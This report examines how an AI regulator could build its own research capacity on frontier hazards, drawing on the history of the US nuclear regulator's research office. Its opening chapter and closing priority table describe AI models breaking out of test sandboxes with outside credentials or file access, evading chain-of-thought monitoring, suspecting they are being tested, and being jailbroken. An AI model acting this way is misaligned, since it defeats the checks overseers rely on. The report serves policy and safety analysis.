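# How a regulator can build its own research capacity on frontier AI hazards

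## Who produces the evidence on frontier AI hazards today

AI hazard science is research on what harm an AI model could cause, how likely that harm is and how well safeguards prevent it. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and most of it comes from the few companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies test each new model before release and publish the results in a system card, which can run to more than 200 pages. Some governments have also set up units to test models. But no authority with legal power over AI companies has yet built anything like the research office of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose staff and contractors check reactor companies' safety claims.

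The term "frontier" refers to the most capable AI models at a given time, so the models it covers keep changing. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used score of general ability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Researchers who study frontier hazards therefore have to start again on a new model every few months.

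### The hazards and how developers test for them

Developers have gone further in admitting danger from cyberattacks than from any other hazard. OpenAI's highest level for models, "Critical", covers those that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. It also covers models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reported that Astra had reached it and that the company had strengthened its protections.

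The concern with biological and chemical weapons is that a model will give would-be attackers expertise they lack. Loss of control is harder to define. It covers cases where a model acts outside the limits people have set and they don't notice, or notice and can't stop it. Developers also watch for models that speed up AI research, since faster progress leaves people less time to catch such behaviour. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first publicly released model at the "High" level for AI self-improvement.

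An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards for vetted users, has examples of the first two. To measure ability, the company tested whether the model could rediscover 1,829 already published software flaws, and it found 89.6% of them. To measure tendency, the company put the model into more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed computing environment), most of which the model could solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, against 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). To learn what a model can be made to do, testers try to talk it past its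 safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, because a low score can mean either that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try hard enough.

### One developer's threshold, test and verdict

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, starts from thresholds in the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy. The two for chemical and biological weapons are defined without numbers. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It crosses "CB-2" if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons.

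To test the model, Anthropic had people work with it on weapons-related problems and ran automated tests of tasks such as designing RNA sequences and predicting which altered virus shells would still package their genetic material. It ran most of the card's evaluations in-house. Its summary cites an outside check on the automation of AI research by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, but none on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities and falls short of CB-2, a judgement it holds "with some uncertainty". It released the public version with the same biological safeguards as the previous model.

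Three weeks later, Anthropic applied the same reasoning to another model. It explained in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the new model had not improved on several weaknesses that the company had considered "disqualifying for CB-2" in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thus both set the threshold and decided which weaknesses kept a model below it.

The card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, shows why such results are hard for a reader to judge. Teams of participants used the model to work on demanding scientific scenarios, and graders scored their reports. In a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, released about seven weeks earlier. But no report to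 date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described persistent failures of judgement, such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes these results and agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed the verdict.

A regulator has to ask the same question, but is worse placed than the company to answer it. A feasibility score of 3 may reflect the model's poor judgement, strict graders, or the operational problems that the teams reported with the software around the model. The regulator has no result of its own to compare with the company's, so someone outside the company would have to run the exercise again to find out which it is.

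An outside estimate gave critics a number and error bars to dispute on the automation of AI research, which they lacked on biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold for automation is a doubling of the pace of its own progress, and in the Mythos 5.2 card the company said it believed that internal use of the model did not have that effect. A few days earlier METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. thezvi quotes a point estimate of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 re-runs of the calculation gave 2 or more, so nobody can confidently say from these numbers that the factor is below 2. The estimate concerned a newer internal model, which thezvi takes to be reasonably close in ability to the released one. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based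 on what it expected from future models. It is unclear whether METR's figure influenced that statement.

### What a regulator would have to own

Regulator-owned research capacity means the staff, tools, access and money that let a public authority answer hazard questions without relying on the firms it oversees. An authority can have more or less of it, and the bacteriophage exercise shows how large the gap is between one level and the next.

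At the lowest level, a regulator reads the company's evidence critically. A handful of specialists could go through the Mythos 5.2 card and ask who the graders were, how the operational problems affected the scores and why CB-2 has no number. This is cheap and catches weak arguments, but the answers still come from the company.

At the next level, the authority repeats the company's tests. It recruits its own participants and graders, gives the participants the same model and the same number of hours, and compares the results. If its teams scored 6 for feasibility where the company's scored 3, either the company had failed to draw out the model's full capabilities or the two sets of graders disagreed about what is feasible, and the authority would want to know either before release. To repeat the tests, it needs the model, preferably in a version without safeguards, and the computing power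 to run it.

The highest level is producing new knowledge by answering questions the company did not ask. Repeating a company's test can show that it was badly run, but the regulator still relies on the company's choice of what to test. If a lack of hands-on laboratory skill stops most would-be weapon makers, for example, a test that grades written reports will miss the danger however often it is repeated. The regulator would have to design its own experiment, perhaps one in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without a model's help.

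Research also differs by purpose and can be confirmatory or anticipatory. Confirmatory research independently checks a safety claim made by a regulated company, so it cannot begin until there is a claim. METR's estimate worked this way, although METR is not a regulator. Anticipatory research prepares a regulator for technology that it will have to judge later. For instance, developers now watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes on the way to an answer. Thezvi reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than its predecessor at evading this monitoring in some tests. If a regulator starts studying other ways to oversee models only when a company applies to release one whose notes nobody can trust, it has started too late. Repeating a firm's tests is nearly always confirmatory, while research that produces new knowledge can serve either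 purpose.

### The public bodies that exist

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear power plants in the United States. Congress gave it a research office in the 1974 law that created the agency, so the NRC both judges the industry's safety claims and pays for independent research on them.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release and studies safeguards, the control of misaligned systems and AI's influence on people. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small testing unit in the Commerce Department that was called CAISI until autumn 2026. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at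 the US center for AI safety*. Both bodies can report their findings to a minister or a company, but neither is a regulator or can order a company to act.

In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It gets much of its expertise from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, whom the Commission appoints for renewable 24-month terms. The panel warns the AI Office of systemic risks and advises it on how to evaluate models. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and models that help improve their successors. The British and American bodies have testers but, unlike the AI Office, no regulatory power.

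### The case for building it, and the case against

The argument for giving regulators their own research capacity starts with the conflict of interest in system cards. The company that earns money from releasing a model also decides what counts as dangerous, tests the model and judges the results. In other industries, governments run their own tests. The Associated Press draws a comparison with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars itself, publishes the data and uses it to set standards. Outside testers of AI need the companies' permission, and the companies can limit their access or stop working with them.

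Companies can also be late to learn about their own models. In the same investor filing, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic admitted that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic disclosed the incident and rated it low in severity. Governments are already making decisions that need evidence. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities.

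The case against is serious, and its best argument is that developers know their models better than anyone else can. They hold every intermediate version from training, the variants without safeguards and the logs of how their own staff use the model. This advantage may be growing. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic compensates with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and interpretability research, which examines the workings inside a model. An outside tester with a few weeks' access to the finished product can do little of this, and the tests they can run are the kind that become less reliable when a model suspects it is being tested.

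Government salaries also cannot match the wages and shares that AI companies can offer the few hundred people who do this work well. AISI has still recruited leaders who once ran teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but a small public team can lose most of its ability when three or four people resign. Politics can also weaken a team. CAISSI's director was out within days of being hired in April 2026, and the successor resigned after a few months. The pace of model releases makes these problems worse. Anthropic alone released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 between the start of September and mid-November, and a public body that takes a year to hire a team and buy computing would have missed all three.

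Finally, private evaluators already exist. Two outside testers, METR and Frontier Design, examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, as did AISI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists separate alignment tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, a private evaluator. A regulator could require such tests and read the results for a fraction of the cost of a laboratory. Speaking to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what government testing is for if the largest companies are encouraged to build internal evaluation systems and hire outside firms.

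Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to require testing but leaves open whether government agencies or licensed third parties would do it. Under his proposal, which Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, regulators could block a model's release or even its internal use. If licensed firms do the testing, the regulator still has to decide which firms deserve a licence and what to do when one of them disagrees with the developer. The dispute is then about how much research a regulator must do itself to make those decisions well.

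## How the US nuclear regulator came to do its own research

In 1974 the US Congress required by law that the body licensing nuclear power plants have a research office. The regulator then, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had just spent two years failing to produce good evidence that a vital safety system would work.

### The dispute over emergency cooling

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to both promote and regulate nuclear power. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes an early conflict between the two jobs. In 1956 the AEC's chairman told Congress that he had promised to attend the groundbreaking of Fermi 1, a new type of reactor planned near Detroit, although his agency had not finished the safety review. The AEC then granted the construction permit, even though its Advisory Committee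 on Reactor Safeguards had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. Two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies later melted, though no radiation escaped. In the 1960s the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half.

The dispute that ended the AEC was about emergency core cooling. In a light-water reactor, the usual commercial type, water carries heat away from the fuel. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes, and the fuel keeps producing heat even after the chain reaction has stopped. In this situation, called a loss-of-coolant accident, the emergency system has to force new water into the core before the fuel overheats. Nobody could test this system by breaking a pipe in a working power plant, so confidence in it rested on calculations and small experiments.

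In early 1971 researchers at the government's reactor testing station in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a rig called Semiscale. They heated a simulated nine-inch core with electricity, let the cooling water escape and injected the emergency water. Steam pressure kept about 90% of the emergency water out of the core, and it left through the simulated break. Semiscale was a crude imitation of a power reactor, and the result may have been due more to the rig's size than to any defect in real plants. But the AEC had no larger experiment that could settle the question.

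Critics of nuclear power raised these doubts in hearings on individual plant licences, and the AEC responded by holding one general hearing to set criteria for every plant. It ran, with breaks, from January 1972 to July 1973. Press reports alleged that the AEC had harassed employees who argued for strict standards and had halted research that cast doubt on the cooling systems. *No Undue Risk*, the NRC's official history, leaves open whether the AEC interfered. But it accepts that safety research had to compete for money with the more popular reactor development programmes in the same agency, and that the staff struggled to write well-supported criteria because they lacked important research.

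The criteria the AEC announced in December 1973 were so strict that some designers made significant changes to their fuel assemblies, and one utility closed an older plant instead of paying for the modifications. A regulator without research can still write a rule, then, but it has to make the rule stricter to allow for what it doesn't know, and companies pay for the extra strictness. Splitting the agency offered something both to critics of the AEC, who wanted an agency whose only mission was safety, and to supporters of nuclear power, who wanted faster licences.

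### What Congress wrote into law

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 made the NRC, which opened on 19 January 1975, responsible for nuclear regulation. According to the NRC's brochure *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* (2010), the act gave reactor development to another new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Five commissioners lead the NRC for staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may come from the same party.

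Section 5845 of title 42 of the U.S. Code places an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research inside the Commission. The commissioners appoint its director and can dismiss them at will, and the director may report directly to the commissioners. The director's listed functions are to recommend research that the Commission needs for licensing and related regulation, and to do that research or contract for it. This wording ties research to regulatory decisions, so the office cannot easily drift into funding general science. The Commission judges what research is necessary, so a company seeking a licence cannot veto research questions.

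Congress barred the new NRC from building its own research facilities, according to the National Academies' *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research*, a chapter of a 1986 review. Instead, the head of every federal agency must supply the research services that the NRC considers necessary and requests, and the NRC pays for them. Agencies must also cooperate in setting priorities for this work and give the NRC information and physical access to their facilities. This opened the national laboratories to the NRC from its first day. These large research sites, which the government owns and contractors mostly run, had already done most of the AEC's safety research. The NRC therefore got experienced reactor researchers and test equipment without having to hire or build either.

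Because the office is established by statute, only Congress can abolish it, a protection most government research units lack. But the section does not guarantee the office a budget or a number of staff, and a director who reports unwelcome results has no job security.

### The experiments in Idaho

The new office's biggest project was the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a working nuclear reactor in Idaho that researchers could drain on purpose. Its core produced 50 megawatts of heat, against about 3,000 in a typical commercial reactor of the same kind. The designers used that ratio to scale down coolant volumes and flow areas where practical, according to the test description *LOFT/L3-, Loss of Fluid Test, 7. NRC L3 Small Break LOCA Experiment*. They wanted events to happen in the same order, and in roughly the same time, as in a full-size plant. Semiscale, a smaller, electrically heated rig,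 was a scale model of LOFT, so researchers could compare the two.

Tests on a reactor sixty times smaller than a power plant can't show directly that the plant is safe, so researchers use computer codes that calculate how water, steam and heat move through a reactor during an accident. They use a code to predict the result of an experiment, run the experiment, and correct the code's description of the physics where the two differ. Once a code has matched experiments of several sizes, with several kinds of break, engineers have grounds to trust it for a full-size plant, where nobody will ever run the experiment.

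The NRC kept its codes in two versions. The "evaluation model" versions had the AEC's cautious criteria built in, and the staff used them in licensing. The "best estimate" versions described the reactor as realistically as researchers could. The difference between the two results is an estimate of the safety margin, which nobody at the 1972 hearings could have stated with confidence.

Through the late 1970s and the 1980s, the Idaho laboratory used LOFT to test different pipe breaks. One large-break test simulated the complete rupture of a main pipe carrying cooled water back to the reactor, while the pumps ran down quickly, and another series simulated small breaks. LOFT was the largest single expense in the NRC's research programme for a decade, and the laboratory received about 40% of the programme's money in both 1975 and 1981, according to the National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial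 Nuclear Research and Development*, an appendix to the same review.

In 1975 the NRC's researchers concentrated on large pipe breaks, the subject of the AEC's hearings. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 was of a different kind. A series of mechanical failures and mistakes in the emergency response partly melted a reactor. The NRC then moved money towards research on more complex accidents and on what escapes from a reactor building when a core melts. Longstreth and colleagues note that, according to later analysis, the government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had pointed to the type of risk that led to Three Mile Island. The regulator therefore had a warning, but it was still spending its research money on pipe breaks, which had caused the last public controversy.

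LOFT did answer the question the government had built it to answer. By the 1980s the accumulated experiments had shown that the cautious licensing assumptions overstated how hot the fuel would get. In 1988 the NRC amended its rule on emergency cooling to let companies use realistic calculations, provided that they also estimated the uncertainty in them. The NRC gathered the evidence in a report, *Compendium of ECCS (Emergency Core Cooling Systems) Research for Realistic LOCA Analysis*. The amended rule kept limits on how hot the metal tubes around the fuel may get, how far they may oxidise and how much hydrogen they may give off.

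The small Semiscale experiments of 1971 led to stricter rules, and the larger experiments that followed allowed the NRC to relax them seventeen years after the Semiscale tests. Reactor companies stood to gain from the relaxation, so the critics of 1972 would have had good reason to reject the evidence for it if it had come only from the companies. Others could also check the results. In *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments*, Modro, Aksan and colleagues (1989) re-examined the data for an international programme that assessed reactor codes. They came from research centres in Austria, Switzerland and Britain, among other places, as well as from Idaho.

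### From a licensing office's request to a guide

Most NRC projects are much smaller than LOFT. They usually begin when an office that licenses or inspects plants sends the researchers a "user need request", a memorandum setting out what it can't currently judge. In request NRO-2015-002, for example, the staff wanted a way to estimate how likely floods of different severity were, because the NRC's methods for assessing how floods could affect a plant were dated and in some cases too cautious.

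The research office planned to establish the technical basis first, then test the methods in pilot studies, and finally write guidance for reviewers and companies. Most of the technical work went to other parts of the government, according to the NRC's *FY2020-22 Planned Research Activities* (2020). The Army Corps of Engineers worked on river and coastal flooding. The US Geological Survey studied how often floods occur, including by examining traces of ancient ones. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory studied extreme local rainfall and the possible effects of climate change, while Oak Ridge National Laboratory studied dams and floods with several causes at once. An NRC staff hydrologist was the contact for the whole programme.

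The programme cost little. In fiscal year 2019 the NRC spent about $1.6 million on it and its other work on natural hazards, plus the time of four full-time staff. By the end of the following year it had published more than ten technical reports and had three pilot studies under way. Meanwhile, the researchers trained colleagues in flood software and helped them review the new flood assessments that plants had to make after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan.

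The guidance took much longer. In its 2020 plan, the office expected to publish a draft for public comment in fiscal year 2022. A year later, in *FY2021-23 Planned Research Activities* (2021), the NRC moved that date to 2023, about eight years after the request. Rivers change slowly enough that such a delay is tolerable, but it would be too long for guidance on frontier AI models.

Some of the office's most useful work needs no outside contractors. Since 1979 the Accident Sequence Precursor programme has used the event reports that plants file to estimate how close each incident came to damaging a reactor core. The NRC uses the results to follow the trend across the whole industry and as an independent check on whether its inspections and the companies' efforts are working. In fiscal year 2021 the programme had no contract money and the equivalent of 2.9 staff, which comes to about $600,000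 at the office's average staff cost. It can run this cheaply because plants have to report their incidents, so the analysts don't need to go looking for data.

Results also go into the computer codes that the office maintains for the whole agency. SAPHIRE calculates the probability of accidents, and MACCS estimates their consequences for health and the economy outside the plant. When a company submits an analysis with its licence application, NRC staff can run their own to check it, which is called confirmatory research. The office does anticipatory research too, on technologies such as digital control systems and molten-salt reactors.

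### How the programme shrank

NRC research spending peaked in 1981 and has not come near that level since. The table shows spending on outside research in the dollars of the time and in 2021 dollars, converted approximately using the US consumer price index.

| Fiscal year | Dollars of the time | 2021 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $52 million | $260 million |
| 1981 | $209 million | $620 million |
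| 1986 (planned) | $108 million | $270 million |
| 2021 | $42 million | $42 million |

The 2021 figure includes travel and $10.6 million carried over from earlier years. It excludes $39 million in salaries and $16 million for a separate university programme. Even so, the office's buying power for outside research had fallen by more than 90% in forty years.

Part of the early fall in funding was reasonable, because LOFT was ending. Idaho's share of the money dropped from 39% in 1981 to less than 18% in 1986, which accounts for about three-fifths of the whole reduction. But the government also planned to close every other large American facility for experiments on current reactors, and the NRC cancelled all its research on advanced ones. Companies are now asking the NRC to license advanced reactors, so it is short of its own evidence on the designs that are newest to it.

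The office's staff shrank far less than its budget. In 1986 the research director had a staff of more than 200 professionals, and in 2021 the office had the equivalent of 197 full-time employees. By then the office, which had once mainly paid for experiments, was spending almost as much on its own staff as on outside work.

The best account of what went wrong is the 1986 review, the National Research Council's *Revitalizing Nuclear Safety Research*. The Council is part of the National Academies and separate from the regulator, which has the same initials. Its committee declined to name a correct budget. It accepted that the Reagan administration's cuts had done damage, but put much of the blame on the regulator's management. It found that the Office of Research and the office that licensed reactors cooperated formally but very little in practice. The researchers wrote letters summarising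 their findings for the licensing staff, who apparently either didn't read them or couldn't use them. The annual long-range plan just described current projects. The five commissioners gave little direction and did not seem to understand the programme.

The committee also found that the NRC had lost research skill. It had merged its research office with the office that wrote standards, hoping to get results into regulation faster. Former standards staff gradually took over research management, and fewer and fewer senior people had ever done research. Seven years after Three Mile Island, the budget included almost no research on human factors, meaning how operators behave and why they make mistakes.

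These failures contributed to the budget cuts. Because the NRC seldom used research to close a safety question for good, it could not show Congress or the White House budget office what the money had bought. Some members of Congress hoped that research would lead to tighter rules, while others hoped that it would loosen them. The committee's main recommendation was that branch-level staff from the two offices meet informally for an hour or two at least once a week. It also wanted peer review of all results and an independent advisory group. It warned against limiting research to the support of existing or planned rules, because the agency would then stop looking for the unexpected.

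The NRC made further cuts after 2014. It had hired staff for a wave of new reactor applications that never arrived, and some existing reactors were closing, which left fewer companies to pay the fees that fund most of its budget. Under a programme called Project Aim, it identified 150 activities to drop or do more cheaply. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC, objected to three of these cuts. The agency ended research on fire risk assessment, saving $935,000, and work on modelling failures of digital control systems, saving $735,000. It also stopped developing methods for tracking radioactive material that reaches water in a severe accident. The group pointed out that the agency's annual conference cost almost the same as the fire research. The cuts did not end all research on fire and digital control systems, since the office's 2021 plan still lists programmes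 on both. But they show how easily a regulator gives up research when its income falls, even when the research is clearly useful and costs less than $1 million.

### Who does the work

National laboratories received 86% of the NRC's research contract money in 1975 and 83% in 1986. The 1986 committee thought this was partly practical, since money moved easily between government bodies, the laboratories had the equipment and the people, and hiring them avoided the appearance of a conflict of interest that contracts with industry could create. The committee praised the laboratories' work but doubted that they had all the best researchers, and it wanted them to compete for contracts with universities and private firms. Universities got only 2.9% of the money in 1986. To avoid competitive bidding, the NRC sometimes told academics to apply to a laboratory for a subcontract, and the committee doubted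 that this was legal.

The laboratories that check reactor safety for the NRC also work for the Department of Energy, which owns them and wants new reactors to succeed. The department planned to spend about $182 million on civilian nuclear research in 1986, at least 70% of it on developing advanced reactors. The 1986 committee did not accuse the laboratories of bias, and the NRC sets the questions for its research and pays for the work. Still, Congress broke up the AEC to separate promoting nuclear power from regulating its safety, and the two kinds of work have continued to share laboratories and sometimes researchers.

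The NRC also gets evidence from industry, through agreements with the Electric Power Research Institute, which the utilities founded in 1972, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), another industry body. In the late 1990s the commissioners chose to let INPO design and run a voluntary system for reporting equipment failures, and the NRC pays for access to the data. Its researchers combine these data with the compulsory event reports to calculate how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and the failure rates go into the models that NRC staff use to judge plants. The 1986 committee had wanted industry to pay for and carry out more research, on the principle that those who benefit should contribute. Using INPO's data saves money, but it also means that some of the numbers in the regulator's independent models come from a system that the regulated companies control.

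### The reorganisation of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to restructure itself, rewrite its rules and decide on new reactor licences within 18 months. On 4 February 2026 the NRC announced a reorganisation that would group its work into three business lines: new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste. According to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026), the plan also responds to an earlier order that requires agencies to cut staff. The new structure took effect in the summer, and the commissioners met on 15 October to review its first 100 days or so, as Nuclear News reported in *NRC reviews first 100 days after reorganization* (2026).

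The research office kept its name and its place outside the business lines, so it still serves the whole agency. The NRC wrote in an April 2026 notice on the *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* that it would rank research by its expected contribution to critical licensing and oversight projects, keep the programme "right-sized" and use work by other agencies, such as the Department of Energy. The office also took over the agency's technical training, including an apprenticeship programme for new regulators. The notice presents this as an expansion, but the office's headcount now includes trainers, so it can rise while the office's research declines.

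The new office has two research divisions and one training division, according to the NRC's current description, *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research*. Engineering and risk analysis share a division, whereas risk analysis had its own in 2021. On paper, the office has kept most of its work, including the codes, the fire programme and the review of accident precursors. One branch now leads the agency's preparations for the use of AI in nuclear plants.

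Staff losses are a greater worry. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. He said those who left were "the very senior, most experienced folks". The White House proposed cutting the NRC's appropriations for fiscal year 2027 by 8.1% and its workforce by a further 196 posts, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. These figures cover the whole agency and don't show how many researchers left. But a research office that depends on a few specialists in each field can lose all its expertise in one when two of them retire.

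Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told the same hearing that if a Department of Energy pilot project tests a new reactor fuel, the NRC "is not going to recreate that". He did not answer directly when senators asked how the agency would judge whether such data were valid. The NRC has since adopted a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects. FedScoop reports in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* that nearly 140 people and organisations commented. Supporters, including the reactor developer Valar Atomics, called the traditional route slow and expensive, while opponents feared that the rule would bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that its safety requirements had not changed and that it would still review every application itself.

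Reusing good data is sensible, and the NRC's own codes depend on old experiments, but the choice of tests depends on who commissions them. The NRC paid for LOFT's tests to find out whether emergency cooling worked, while a department running a pilot project wants its reactor to succeed and chooses its tests accordingly. A regulator can still use such results if it has people who can spot when a needed test wasn't run, but the NRC has been losing those people.

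The office is also about to lose a reviewer. In the late 1970s Congress began requiring the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to report to Congress every year on NRC research, and the duty was later reduced to a review every three years. A rule published in November 2026 ends those reviews from 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The loss may be small, since the 1986 review found that the annual reports had no apparent effect and recommended that Congress drop the requirement. But the 1986 review also recommended a separate panel of independent experts to advise the research director, and the new rule only leaves the Commission free to ask the advisory committee for particular studies.

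Opinions differ on how harmful these changes are. Longstreth and colleagues, who want faster licensing, see signs that the recent reforms are working, but warn that further restructuring could slow the agency down and reduce public trust in it. Critics worry more about political control. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026), former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane says that political influence on a regulator puts the entire country at risk, and cites the collusion between government and utility that preceded Fukushima. Nilsen also reports a proposal to cut the NRC's inspection hours by 40%. Fewer inspections would hurt research as well, because researchers learn from the faults that inspectors find and plants have missed.

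### The conditions the office rested on

The NRC can refuse a licence, so a company that wants to run a reactor has to give the agency its data and answer its questions. The government already owned laboratories with reactors, test rigs and experienced staff, so Congress could forbid the NRC to build its own and still expect research from it. Reactor experiments stay valid for decades because water and steel behave as they did when LOFT was running, whereas a developer may replace an AI model within months of a test. Licensees' fees recover most of the agency's annual appropriation from Congress, but research comes under pressure when the industry shrinks. An independent commission, with fixed terms and a limit on members from any one party, protected the researchers from politicians who wanted more reactors. Macfarlane and other critics believe the president's orders are now undoing that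 protection.

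## Choosing the questions and building an in-house team

The NRC's researchers usually start from a request by colleagues who license or inspect something. A new AI regulator has few such colleagues and far more questions than researchers, so it has to decide which questions its own staff should study. Britain's AISI never had a licensing office to serve. Its three years of work show what a public team can find out, but also that little may change as a result when nobody in the organisation can issue an order.

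### Four tests for a hazard question

The first test of a research question is whether its answer would change something the regulator does. Before work starts, staff should write down which decision is pending and which result would settle it. "How good is this model at hacking?" fails because no answer to it points to a particular decision. "Can this model take over a small company's network without help?" passes if the regulator has decided that, should the answer be yes, it will ask for the model to go only to vetted users. Anthropic's CB-2 verdict lacked a deciding result of this kind.

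The motive test is whether the developer has a reason to answer the question wrongly or not at all. A developer has a reason to answer wrongly when an honest answer would delay a release. It is more likely not to answer when the harm falls on people who aren't its customers, or when the question requires comparing companies, because no company can test its rivals' unreleased models.

If a university or non-profit has the skill and access to study a question, the regulator can read or fund its work instead of doing the research in-house. But some questions need things only a state has, such as secret intelligence about what attackers can already do.

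The last test of a question is how long its answer will stay valid. A measurement of one AI model may be out of date in a few months, while a finding about how people respond to arguments can last for years. A question isn't worth starting on if its answer will be out of date before the decision is made. When answers go out of date quickly and the decision keeps coming back, the regulator should own the test and employ the people who run it, because it will need to test every new model. When the answer will last, one commissioned study may be enough.

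A question belongs in-house, then, if a decision depends on the answer, the developer can't be trusted to provide it, and nobody else can answer the question. If others can, the regulator should commission the work. If the developer has no reason to mislead, the regulator can leave the testing to the developer and check a sample.

Applied strictly, the decision test would rule out most anticipatory research, and the 1986 review of the NRC warned against doing that. The regulator should therefore count decisions it expects to face within, say, three years, even if it lacks the power to make them today. It should also reserve some staff time, perhaps a fifth, for questions that fail even this looser test. Otherwise it will study whatever caused the last scandal, as the NRC did with pipe breaks before Three Mile Island.

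### Sorting four questions

The table applies the tests to four questions that AISI has worked on.

| Question | Decision it could change | Developer's motive | Who else can answer | Expiry | Best done by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can attackers get past this model's safeguards? | Whether the public may use it | Strong reason to overstate the safeguards | Few, and only with permission | Each update | Own staff |
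| Can it attack a network unaided? | Whether to limit it to vetted users | Mixed | Private testers, other governments | Months | Own staff, with a permanent test |
| Does it act outside the limits people set? | How much freedom the company may give it internally | Strong reason not to look | METR, Apollo Research | Each model, though detection methods last longer | Own staff for methods, company logs for data |
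| Does it change voters' minds? | Few, outside election law | Little reason to ask | Universities | Years | Commissioned study |

Safeguards are the top priority for a regulator's in-house research. Developers have a reason to neglect them, because stronger safeguards cost money and irritate paying customers by refusing harmless requests. Academics can't easily do this research instead, because a working jailbreak is dangerous to publish.

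Cyberattack capability is an unusual case because companies disclose it. OpenAI, for example, publicly put Astra at its highest cyber level. Developers also have some reason to exaggerate, because hacking skill appeals to customers who defend networks. A public test would be useful mainly because each company uses its own test, so a regulator can't rank models from different companies by reading their system cards.

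Persuasion ranks lowest for a typical AI regulator, because anyone can run experiments on public chatbots and open-weight models, whose trained parameters are free to download, and few AI regulators could act on the results. A regulator with duties over elections would rank it higher. AISI still has an in-house group on human influence, and the group's results are among the institute's most original, which is a fair argument for not applying the ranking too rigidly.

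### How Britain assembled its team

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them", according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. He announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park. Its early job adverts, which Wired-Gov carried in January 2024, were for people to build teams on cyber misuse and on loss of control.

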